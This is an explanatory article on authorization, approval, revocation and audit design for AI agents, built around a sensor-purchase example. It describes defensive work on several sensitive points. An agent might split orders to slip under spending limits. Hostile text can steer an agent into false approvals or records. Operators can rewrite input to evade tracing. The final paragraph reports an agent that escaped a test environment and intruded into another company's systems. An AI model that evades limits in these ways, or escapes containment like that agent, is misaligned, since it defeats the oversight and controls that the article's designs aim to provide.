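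Circumstances can also change after someone approves an action. In their November survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a delayed operation may run after its approval has lapsed, and that retrying an operation whose outcome is unknown may carry it out twice. If the supplier raises its price to €27 before processing the order, it should reject the order and let the service ask Ben again. If the supplier accepts the order but its confirmation gets lost, the service may send everything again. The supplier can then recognise `A-1207` and repeat its confirmation instead of shipping another 400 sensors.

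This kind of approval doesn't yet have an agreed format. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft first posted in June, proposes one in which a named approver signs the exact action with a key that only the approver holds. Anyone can check the resulting receipt offline. But an offline check can't show whether someone has already used the approval, so the supplier still needs its list of used numbers. The August version presents the receipt as one piece of evidence that other formats can carry, not as a replacement for them.

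### Why the supplier needs a signature it cannot make

The company and the supplier could protect the approval with a shared secret instead. Both would hold the same key, and the service would compute a short code from the key and the order:

*code = MAC(shared key, order)*

The supplier would recompute the message authentication code (MAC) and compare the result with the one it received. This would detect a change from 400 to 4,000 as reliably as a signature would, and it would be faster.

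In a dispute, though, the code has the same weakness as xChk's approval records. If the company denied ordering 4,000 sensors, the supplier could show a judge an order with a valid code, but the supplier could have computed that code itself. The supplier knows that it didn't, so it can trust the order, but it can't use the code to prove to anyone else that the company sent it.

With a public-key signature, the supplier can check Ben's approval but can't forge it. A judge who has Ben's public key, and evidence that it is his, can repeat the check without trusting the supplier or the company. Kodathala and colleagues make this distinction about Kodathala's earlier control system for agents. Its records relied on a shared key, so they gave outsiders no such proof.

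It also matters whose key makes the signature. If the company's approval service signs a record with its own key and writes "Ben" in a field, the signature proves only that the service issued the record, not that Ben had a key or saw the order.

### What Ben sees when he signs

Even Ben's own signature doesn't prove that he knew what he was approving, because a passkey signs the challenge without displaying it. Ben couldn't interpret a string of 64 hexadecimal characters even if he saw it, so he relies on the page on his phone to show what the hash represents. If the agent wrote the text on that page, he might read "400 sensors, €10,000" while his passkey signed the hash of an order for 4,000. The supplier would find that the order, the hash and the signature all matched.

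The remedy is a trusted display, in which code the agent can't influence writes the approval text from the same stored order it hashes. In an October 2026 study, Kodathala and colleagues found that language models and simulated people acting as approvers generally caught far more harmful requests when trusted code wrote the approval text than when the agent did.

According to Yu and colleagues, such a display must always produce the same text from the same order, include every field, and run in a program the approver can trust. Including every field is hard on a phone screen. Ben will read four lines but perhaps not forty, and if the service shortens the order, it might leave out the delivery address that an attacker changed. One compromise is to put any detail that differs from previous orders at the top and keep the rest visible below.

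*OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026), an Internet-Draft, binds the text shown to the approver into the signed approval, along with evidence about the phone's integrity. If the text showed 400 and the order was for 4,000, an investigator could later see the mismatch. The evidence about the phone helps because malware on it could display one text and submit another.

In the six steps above, the text comes from the company's own service. An intruder who controlled that service could trick Ben and get his genuine signature on the wrong order. The supplier can prove which order Ben's key signed, but it has to trust the company's claim that Ben saw that order.

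### Three designs for binding approvals

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) and a design from Microsoft all tie an approval to an exact action, but they leave different checks to the supplier.

**AP2** is for purchases by agents. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the buyer sees a purchase on a trusted surface and then signs a mandate for it. A second kind, the open mandate, sets limits for purchases the agent makes while the buyer is away. The merchant can check the buyer's signature, which makes AP2 the closest of the three to what Ana's supplier needs. Kodathala and colleagues cite a separate security analysis arguing that a valid signature on a mandate doesn't guarantee that the purchase reflects what the buyer wanted.

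**SUDP** is for services that accept only an API key. Yu and colleagues give the key to a custodian, a separate program that stores it in encrypted form. For the sensor order:

1. The agent proposes an order *o*. The description includes the action, who may carry it out, when the approval expires and how many times it may be used.
2. The custodian issues a random number, *r*, that works once and lasts a few minutes.
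3. Ben reviews the order, and his passkey signs *H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))*, where *H* is a hash function and the label prevents anyone from using the signature for another purpose.
4. In the same step, the passkey produces a secret value. Ben's phone uses it to derive a key and sends that key to the custodian over an encrypted channel.
5. The custodian checks the signature, uses the derived key to unlock the API key, and places the order. The agent receives only the result.

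Ben's approval therefore makes the API key readable, as well as satisfying a rule in the custodian's software. Someone who stole the custodian's stored data still couldn't read the API key without one of the enrolled passkeys. But if Ben deleted the only enrolled passkey, the company couldn't read the API key either.

In tests with a simulated passkey, SUDP added 0.76 milliseconds to a call. This excludes the time Ben needs to read the order and unlock his phone, which would be thousands of times longer. Yu and colleagues prove most of the security properties they aimed for, assuming the order contains every detail that affects what the service does. An intruder who controls the custodian while it is using the API key can still steal the key, unless secure hardware isolates the program.

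SUDP changes less for Ana's supplier than for her company. The custodian uses the supplier's existing interface, so the supplier receives an ordinary call with a valid API key and no proof that Ben agreed. SUDP also allows the service itself to act as custodian. The supplier would then check Ben's signature directly, but it would have to adopt the protocol.

**Microsoft's design** is part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that Microsoft (2026) released in April to control what agents do while they run. Microsoft accepted the design in June, which means, according to the toolkit's index of design decisions, *Architecture Decision Records*, that developers have implemented it. The approval covers a hash of the exact action, and the system is fail-closed, so the action doesn't run if the approval is missing or invalid. According to Kodathala and colleagues, who tested the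 implementation, the binding works well and the design rules out language models as approvers. A company can also require several people to agree, and one of Microsoft's example configurations requires two approvals within 30 minutes.

But the approver doesn't sign the action, and the application that uses the toolkit has to provide the display and prevent the agent from accessing the approval. This approach suits actions inside one company, where everyone already trusts the company's systems. The supplier would have to rely on the company's account of what Ben did.

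| | AP2 | SUDP | Microsoft's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the approval tied to the exact action? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the approver sign the action? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What displays the action? | A trusted surface | A trusted program on the approver's side | The application that uses the toolkit |
| What can Ana's supplier check? | The buyer's signature | Normally only an API key | The company's own statement |

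### Approval fatigue

Tying an approval to the exact action protects the company only if Ben reads what he is approving. When every approval covers one action, he gets more requests, and each contains more detail.

NIST compares the effect of agents asking for approval too often, even without an attacker, to an attack on login systems in which someone with a stolen password sends the victim repeated login prompts until the victim approves one. NIST warns that such frequent requests undermine the accountability that approvals are supposed to create. If Ben approves an order without reading it, his signature is as valid as if he had studied it, and it would be as useful to the supplier in court.

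Sorting actions by risk can reduce the number of approval requests. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lets agents read data without approval, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and treats financial transactions as higher-risk. It recommends using fixed rules to classify actions. A language model that had read the same hostile web page as the agent might classify a dangerous order as harmless.

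Another way is to combine requests. SUDP lets Ben approve an ordered list of actions with one signature if his screen shows the whole list. This would work well for twelve orders that are ready on Monday morning, but not for orders whose details depend on what the agent finds on Thursday. NIST also mentions approved "flight plans" for agents, which AI companies are developing partly to reduce this fatigue.

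When nobody can list the actions in advance, Ben has to approve limits instead. Zhou and Zhang distinguish grants from approvals. A grant gives an agent part of a person's authority under stated conditions, while an approval permits a particular sensitive action or expands the grant. A mandate is a grant that the person has signed.

### A mandate of €2,000 per order and €10,000 per month

Suppose Ben is tired of approving small orders and signs a mandate for December with these terms:

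- **Agent:** the holder of the purchasing agent's key
- **Suppliers:** three companies on an approved list
- **Goods:** electronic components
- **Limit per order:** €2,000
- **Limit per month:** €10,000
- **Ask Ben first:** for anything outside these limits
- **Expires:** 31 December

He signs the mandate almost the same way he signs a single order. In Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, described earlier, the passkey's challenge is the hash of the mandate, so changing €2,000 to €20,000 would invalidate his signature. The mandate also specifies how well the agent's key must be protected and whether the agent may delegate to other agents.

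Let *x* be the amount of a new order and *S* the total that the agent has already spent or reserved this month under the mandate. The order may go ahead without Ben if:

*x ≤ €2,000 and S + x ≤ €10,000*

Here is how a month might go:

| Order | Amount | Monthly total if accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,800 | €1,800 | Accepted |
| 2 | €2,000 | €3,800 | Accepted |
| 3 | €2,400 | – | Over the limit per order, so the service asks Ben |
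| 4 | €2,000 | €5,800 | Accepted |
| 5 | €2,000 | €7,800 | Accepted |
| 6 | €1,900 | €9,700 | Accepted |
| 7 | €500 | €10,200 | Over the monthly limit, so the service asks Ben |

Ben answers two requests instead of seven. The table assumes that orders he approves separately don't count towards the monthly total, but the company would have to decide whether they do. It would also need to keep *S* in one central record.

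Under this mandate, the agent could buy all 400 sensors without asking anyone by splitting the order. The original order costs €10,000, so the agent would have to ask before placing it. But 80 sensors cost exactly €2,000, and the agent could place five such orders at the start of the month. It might do this without malice, just to finish its task. The company could add together all orders for the same item within a week and compare the total with the €2,000 limit. Otherwise, Ben should treat signing the mandate as approving a €10,000 purchase.

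Calendar months create a similar problem if Ben signs a new mandate each month. The agent could spend €10,000 on 31 December and another €10,000 on 1 January. A limit over any 30 consecutive days would prevent this.

Ben no longer sees the individual orders. When he signs the mandate, he knows which agent may buy, from whom, and how much it can spend, but not which components it will choose, how many, at what unit price, or why. The reseller's trick with the discontinued sensors would still work, because the agents could buy 83 of them at €24 each, for €1,992, and every check would succeed. The mandate also doesn't restrict the delivery address, so an order sent to a stranger's address would be within its limits.

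Ben's signature now proves to the supplier that he accepted the limits, not that he approved a particular order. Ganesan distinguishes the two with flags in each signed request. One shows that the agent is acting within its mandate, and the other shows that a person approved this specific action. A supplier could accept the first for €500 of cables but require the second for goods it can't take back.

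Ben can regain some control by narrowing the mandate. He might allow only sensor model S40, at no more than €26 each, delivered to the company's main site. The agent would then ask again whenever that model was out of stock, so each restriction brings back some of the interruptions he was trying to avoid. It makes sense to restrict the details that could do the most damage. Blackburn and colleagues require a new approval for a new payee, a changed destination, a higher amount or an irreversible payment method.

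The company could also send Ben a list of orders at the end of each week. That wouldn't delay the agent, and he might notice the discontinued sensors, although the supplier may already have shipped them by then.

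## Ending access and keeping evidence

Ana leaves the company at 10:05 on a Friday morning, while her purchasing agent is still running. It has engaged the comparison agent, which is collecting sensor prices, and the ordering agent, which holds a token for the supplier. Ben has also approved an order that nobody has placed yet. The company has to deal with each of these separately.

| What exists when Ana leaves | What should end | What may continue |
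|---|---|---|
| Ana's login | All of it, at once | Nothing |
| The purchasing agent's key | Its use under Ana's grant | The agent, with a new grant from a new owner |
| The other two agents' tokens | Every token that depends only on Ana's grant | Work that these agents do for other people |
| Ben's unused approval | The approval | The order, if the new owner wants it and Ben signs again |
| Queued orders and reserved goods | Anything the supplier has not accepted | Deliveries the supplier has accepted |

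Ben's approval is easy to overlook. He still works at the company, so his signature stays valid until the approval expires, and the company has to withdraw the approval explicitly to end it sooner.

### Handing the agent to a new owner

Companies have procedures for employees who join, change jobs or leave. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that agents have no such lifecycle, so companies often run them under a person's credentials. If Ana's company did that, closing her account when she left would stop the agent in the middle of a task, and leaving it open would let her keep her access.

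South recommends managing agents separately from any one user's account, and describes an experimental extension of SCIM, the standard for updating staff records across systems. The extension gives each agent its own record, with owners and group memberships. The company could then replace Ana with her colleague Farah as the agent's owner, or delete the record if nobody wants the agent. Deleting the record does more than revoking the agent's credentials, which may leave its registration and its trust relationships with other systems in place for an attacker to exploit later.

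Farah's new grant should replace Ana's, because changing the owner's name leaves the agent with the authority Ana gave it. If Farah may order only up to €5,000, the agent's limit has to fall from €10,000 to €5,000. The agent should also get a new key if Ana could have copied the old one. Ben would then have to sign a new mandate, because the old one names the old key.

### Work that continues after the agent stops

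Suppose that before Ana left, the purchasing agent reserved 400 sensors and put a message in another company's queue to confirm the reservation at noon. At 10:05 the IT department cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and ends its process. All three steps succeed, but at noon the queue still sends the confirmation, and the supplier ships the sensors.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use a similar example to argue that none of these steps proves that an agent's authority has ended. Under both MCP and A2A, cancelling a task is a request, which may arrive too late to stop work already under way. They propose a stricter procedure:

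1. The company retires Ana's grant, so nobody can issue new credentials under it.
2. Every service involved installs a "fence" at the point where an action takes effect. The fence rejects anything that still relies on the retired grant.
3. Each service accounts for the work it accepted before its fence went up and for any messages it passed to other services.
4. A verifier combines these reports and concludes that the old authority has ended, that it has not, or that the evidence is insufficient. A service that fails to answer counts as insufficient evidence.

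In tests that used no real outside services, cancelling a task or retiring the grant without a fence let an already scheduled action through, while doing both blocked it. A service that offers no way to query, block or confirm pending work can never support a positive result, and this is probably true of most suppliers' systems today.

The company can install fences in its own systems, but it needs other organisations' cooperation to install them elsewhere. Reid and colleagues base their analysis of agent systems on this loss of control, distinguishing agents controlled by one organisation from those under shared rules and those on the open internet.

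### How long a withdrawn token keeps working

Assume that the company's server issued the ordering agent a 60-minute token at 10:00 and withdrew it at 10:05. How long the supplier continues to accept the token depends on how it checks:

- **Offline.** The supplier checks only the signature and the expiry time. Both remain good until 11:00, so the token works for another 55 minutes. A token withdrawn immediately after issue would work for the full hour.
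- **With a saved status.** The supplier asks the company's server whether the token is valid and saves the answer for five minutes. If it last asked at 10:04, it accepts the token until 10:09.
- **With a check at each request.** The first request after 10:05 fails.
- **With a pushed notice.** The token stops working when the company's notice arrives and the supplier acts on it. If the notice gets lost and the supplier has no other check, the token works until 11:00.

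For a supplier that saves the status, the longest delay is:

*min(remaining life of the token, time for which the supplier saves the status)*

An agent that makes one request per second could make 3,300 requests in 55 minutes, but only 240 in four. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that an agent's speed therefore matters as much as the length of the delay. He simulated an agent making 100 calls per time step, with a token that lasted 60 steps:

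| Method | Most calls possible after withdrawal | Calls in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | Speed × token lifetime | 6,000 |
| Check on use | Speed × (network delay + checking delay) | 2,400 |
| Pushed notice | Speed × network delay | 500 |
| Limit of 50 uses | 50 | 50 |

All ten runs of each method gave the same figure, so the simulation mainly confirms the arithmetic and provides little evidence about real networks. Still, a limit on uses helps because a faster agent reaches it sooner but cannot exceed it. South also recommends such limits where revocation may be slow.

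The limit applies to each permission separately, so three agents with 50 uses each could make 150 calls. The limit also has to suit the action. Fifty extra price enquiries are harmless, but 50 orders of €10,000 would cost €500,000, so a permission to place large orders should work only once. Someone other than the agent has to keep the count, since a compromised agent could ignore its own count.

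Oswal and Cadeddu's control system consults a stop switch before every action, so the check has to be fast, and the agents stop working when the control system is down. Offline checks avoid this dependence, but Subramanian and Sengupta observe that a token is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke if the recipient can check everything about it by itself. The supplier could reasonably check price enquiries offline and ask for a live status before accepting a €10,000 order.

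### Pushed notices

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending security notices between organisations. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved its final version in September 2025, together with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). The notices CAEP defines include those saying that a session has ended, a credential has changed or a token's contents have changed (OpenID Foundation, *Shared Signals Working Group*). The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID CAEP 1.0* covers "human or robotic users", so the company could use it for both Ana and her agents.

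When Ana leaves, the company's identity provider would send the supplier a signed notice that her session had ended. The supplier would match the notice to the tokens it had accepted and block those tokens. In Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, the program that holds the agent's keys also subscribes to these notices and destroys the keys when it receives one.

This works only if the supplier has agreed to receive notices and can link Ana's session to the ordering agent's token, which may not mention that session. Notices can also get lost, and a supplier that receives none can't tell whether nothing has happened or the connection has failed. The company can send a test notice to check the connection, but the supplier still needs expiry times as a backup.

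*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026) specifies what both sides must support for their products to work together. The profile is not final. On 15 September, the working group decided to revise it and restart both review periods, which last 15 and 60 days (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

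### How a chain can outlive its source

When agents pass tokens along, access can last long after the first token ends. Jones and colleagues state that token exchange creates no "tight linkage" between the old token and the new one. The server may give the new token a later expiry time, and the standard does not require it to revoke the new token when the old one is revoked. The standard also allows the server to issue a refresh token, which an agent can use to get new access tokens after the original credential has ended.

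Suppose Ana's token expires at 11:00 and every new token lasts an hour:

| Time | Event | New token expires |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Ana's token goes to the purchasing agent | 11:00 |
| 10:04 | The purchasing agent exchanges it for a token for the ordering agent | 11:04 |
| 10:05 | Ana leaves, and the company revokes her token | – |
| 11:00 | The ordering agent exchanges its own token for another | 12:00 |
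| 11:55 | It does so again | 12:55 |

If the server checks only whether the token it receives is valid, this can continue indefinitely. Two rules prevent it. The server should never let a new token expire later than the one it came from:

*expiryᵢ₊₁ ≤ expiryᵢ*

Each time it issues a token, it should also check that Ana's original grant still exists. The first rule alone would end the whole chain by 11:00. The second rule would block the 11:00 exchange in the table, but the ordering agent's existing token would still work until 11:04.

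Shorter-lived tokens end access sooner, but a long chain of agents can undo part of the benefit. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest tokens that last about five minutes, and note that the delay in ending access then depends on the length of the chain. If each of three agents in a row can give the next one a new five-minute token just before its own expires, the last agent may keep its access for about 15 minutes. The expiry rule reduces this to five minutes, but all three agents then have to renew at about the same time.

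### Short tokens and agents that run for weeks

Short-lived tokens are awkward for long jobs. An agent that waits three weeks for sensor prices to fall would need 6,048 five-minute tokens if it stayed active throughout. Ana can't log in for each renewal, so the agent needs a longer-lasting credential, such as a refresh token or a private key. Anyone who can use that credential can also get new tokens, so the short lifetime protects the company only if the server might refuse to renew.

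A sensible arrangement is a grant that lasts three weeks, with tokens that last minutes. Each time a token is renewed, the server checks that the grant still exists and that its owner still works at the company and has the necessary authority. The agent can keep working while Ana is on holiday, but if she leaves the company, it loses access within minutes unless Farah has taken over.

Even perfect revocation would not take back what the agent had already obtained. Zhou and Zhang note that a saved result can remain after the agent loses access to its source. If the comparison agent had copied a supplier's confidential price list, the company would have to find and delete the copy separately.

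### Withdrawing one link in a graph

The comparison agent may also work for the maintenance department. In that case, the delegations form a graph with two routes to the same agent:

- Ana → purchasing agent → comparison agent and ordering agent
- maintenance department → maintenance agent → comparison agent

When the company withdraws Ana's grant, the purchasing and ordering agents should lose their authority, but the comparison agent should keep what it has from the maintenance department. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for deciding this. Let *G* be the graph of delegations, *e* the withdrawn link, and *reach* the set of agents that have at least one valid route from a trusted source. The agents that lose authority are:

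*reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})*

These are the agents that had a route before the company removed the link and have none afterwards. It would be simpler to revoke everything below the purchasing agent, but that would also stop the comparison agent's work for the maintenance department. Revoking only the agents that the company runs would also be simpler, but it would miss the ordering agent if another company hosted it.

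Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 500 recorded runs of agent workflows built with LangGraph, a common toolkit. The runs covered 25 combinations of workflow and input, each repeated 20 times. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid route, VERA preserved the agent, whereas revoking everything below the link stopped it. The method limited to one organisation missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed an organisational boundary. The workflows were controlled, so the results don't show how often such cases arise in practice.

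A program that withdraws several links together has to check their combined effect. If the maintenance department also withdraws its link, the comparison agent should stop. But a program that checks each withdrawal separately will find a route through the other link both times and leave the agent running. In about 21% of nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals from random graphs, this mistake left at least one agent running that should have stopped.

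VERA lets the supplier check the result without contacting a central server. The delegating organisation signs each link, and the receiving agent's organisation signs a complete list of the links it has accepted, so the supplier can detect if anyone hides a valid route. The check took about 0.46 seconds for a graph of 2,000 agents, and the supplier would run it once per update instead of on every request.

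The rule assumes that any one route is enough, so it would be wrong for an agent that needs the consent of two departments. It determines who should lose access but does not transmit that decision, so the delays described above still apply. It also does not handle organisations that sign conflicting statements.

Keeping the comparison agent active also risks letting it finish Ana's job using the maintenance department's authority. Zhu and Wang therefore require an explicit, recorded switch before work can continue under another grant. The maintenance department's grant would have to cover that work by itself.

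### Records that other people can check

Six months later, the company might deny that it authorised an order, and Ana would no longer be there to ask. An ordinary log is weak evidence in such a dispute because the company that benefits from it also wrote it and could have edited it.

A hash chain makes edits easier to detect. Each entry's hash covers the previous hash as well as the new record:

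*hₙ = Hash(hₙ₋₁ ‖ record n)*

A recording service then signs *hₙ*. As in an HDP token, changing one record invalidates every signature from that point on.

The agent should not sign these records itself, since hostile text could lead it to write a false account. In Ganesan's design, the authenticator writes a record whenever it signs or refuses a request, using its separate evidence key. Each party should also sign what it knows directly: Ben his approval, the authenticator the agent's request, and the supplier its acceptance. The supplier should keep the token and the status answer it relied on, because a later check will show only that the token is no longer valid.

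Someone who controls both the records and the evidence key can still rewrite the entire chain and sign it again, as Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge about their own ledger. Only a person with an earlier copy could detect the change. Ganesan therefore includes the latest hash in every signed request, so the supplier and other relying parties automatically collect copies of it.

The company can also periodically send its latest hash to a public transparency log, an independent service that adds the hash to a list and returns a signed receipt. The service doesn't need to see the orders. SCITT, the design that Ganesan uses, makes it possible to detect if someone later deletes an entry or shows different versions of the list to different people. But if the company registers a hash every hour, someone with the evidence key could still rewrite up to an hour of records that nobody outside the company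 had seen.

| What happens | What the signed chain reveals | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes or removes a record in the middle | The hashes no longer match | – |
| Someone removes the latest records | Nothing | A later hash held by the supplier or a transparency log |
| Nobody records an action | Nothing | The supplier's own records |
| A thief signs false records with a stolen evidence key | Nothing | Receipts that date the genuine records |

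It is especially hard to prove that an action was left out of the record. Ganesan reduces this risk by having the authenticator record every action that needs its signature and send a signed message at regular intervals, so that an interruption leaves a visible gap. An administrator could still stop the authenticator, and actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, would be recorded only if the agent's own software reported them.

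It is also easy to claim by mistake that an exported file is complete, because every record in it may be genuine even though others are missing. Oswal and Cadeddu found this error in their own system and changed it to mark an export as incomplete unless it could establish that no records were missing.

After a key is stolen, its signatures are no longer convincing by themselves, because the thief can sign a new record and write any date into it. A receipt from before the theft is still good evidence that the record it covers existed at that time. Ganesan's design also replaces the evidence key in a way meant to prevent a thief with the current key from signing as if in an earlier period.

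Even if the record is complete and no keys were stolen, it proves only which keys signed. An investigator would need other evidence, such as Ben's emails or testimony, to determine whether he understood the order. The log might include the agent's explanation for choosing the supplier, but the model generated that text too, and it may not reflect what caused the choice. The investigator would often learn more from the web pages and instructions the agent had received.

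### Tracing an agent that shows no identity

All these records depend on the agent having identified itself. If an unknown agent flooded the supplier with false orders, the supplier would have no key or operator's name to trace it by. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the account behind such an agent.

The method works for agents whose model runs at an outside vendor, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The supplier sees the orders but not the vendor's account records, while the vendor sees text going to its model but not the harm the agent causes. Chocron and colleagues connect the two with a planted signal:

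1. The supplier reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority puts a distinctive signal where the agent will read it, for example an unusual reference number in the supplier's reply.
3. The agent sends the text to its model, and the vendor logs it with the customer's account.
4. The authority gives the vendor the signal and a narrow period to search.
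5. The vendor returns the matching accounts or investigates them itself.

A reference number works well against a careless operator. In the conversation and hacking tests where nobody filtered the agent's input, the vendor recovered every planted code. But an operator who wants to hide can rewrite all incoming text before the model sees it. The authority then plants a secret combination of broader properties, such as a customer's tone, habits of speech and topic, and the vendor uses a classifier to look for sessions with enough of these properties.

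Chocron and colleagues tested this with synthetic conversations, copies of web pages and an agent attempting hacking exercises. These are their main results with five planted properties, of which the vendor had to find three in conversations and four in the other settings:

| Setting | Marked sessions found | After general rephrasing | After rewriting aimed at the properties | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
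|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

If 10,000 conversations were active during the search period, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 wrong matches, so the vendor should treat the list of matches as a starting point for an investigation and not suspend every account on it. A stricter setting with nine properties reduced false matches in conversations to 0.2%, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. The web and hacking results may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones.

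An operator who knows the full list of possible properties can hide much better, as the conversation results show. But in a separate test with six properties, targeted rewriting also cut the hacking agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. An operator could instead discard every suspicious input, but at the strict setting for conversations this would also discard 84% of the unmarked ones.

The method cannot trace an operator who runs the model on their own computers. It works only if the authority reaches the agent while it is still active and the vendor keeps logs and cooperates. A successful search identifies an account, which the operator may have stolen or opened under a false name.

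Chocron and colleagues cite a 2026 case that shows why even this would be useful. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test, but Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic. The source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.
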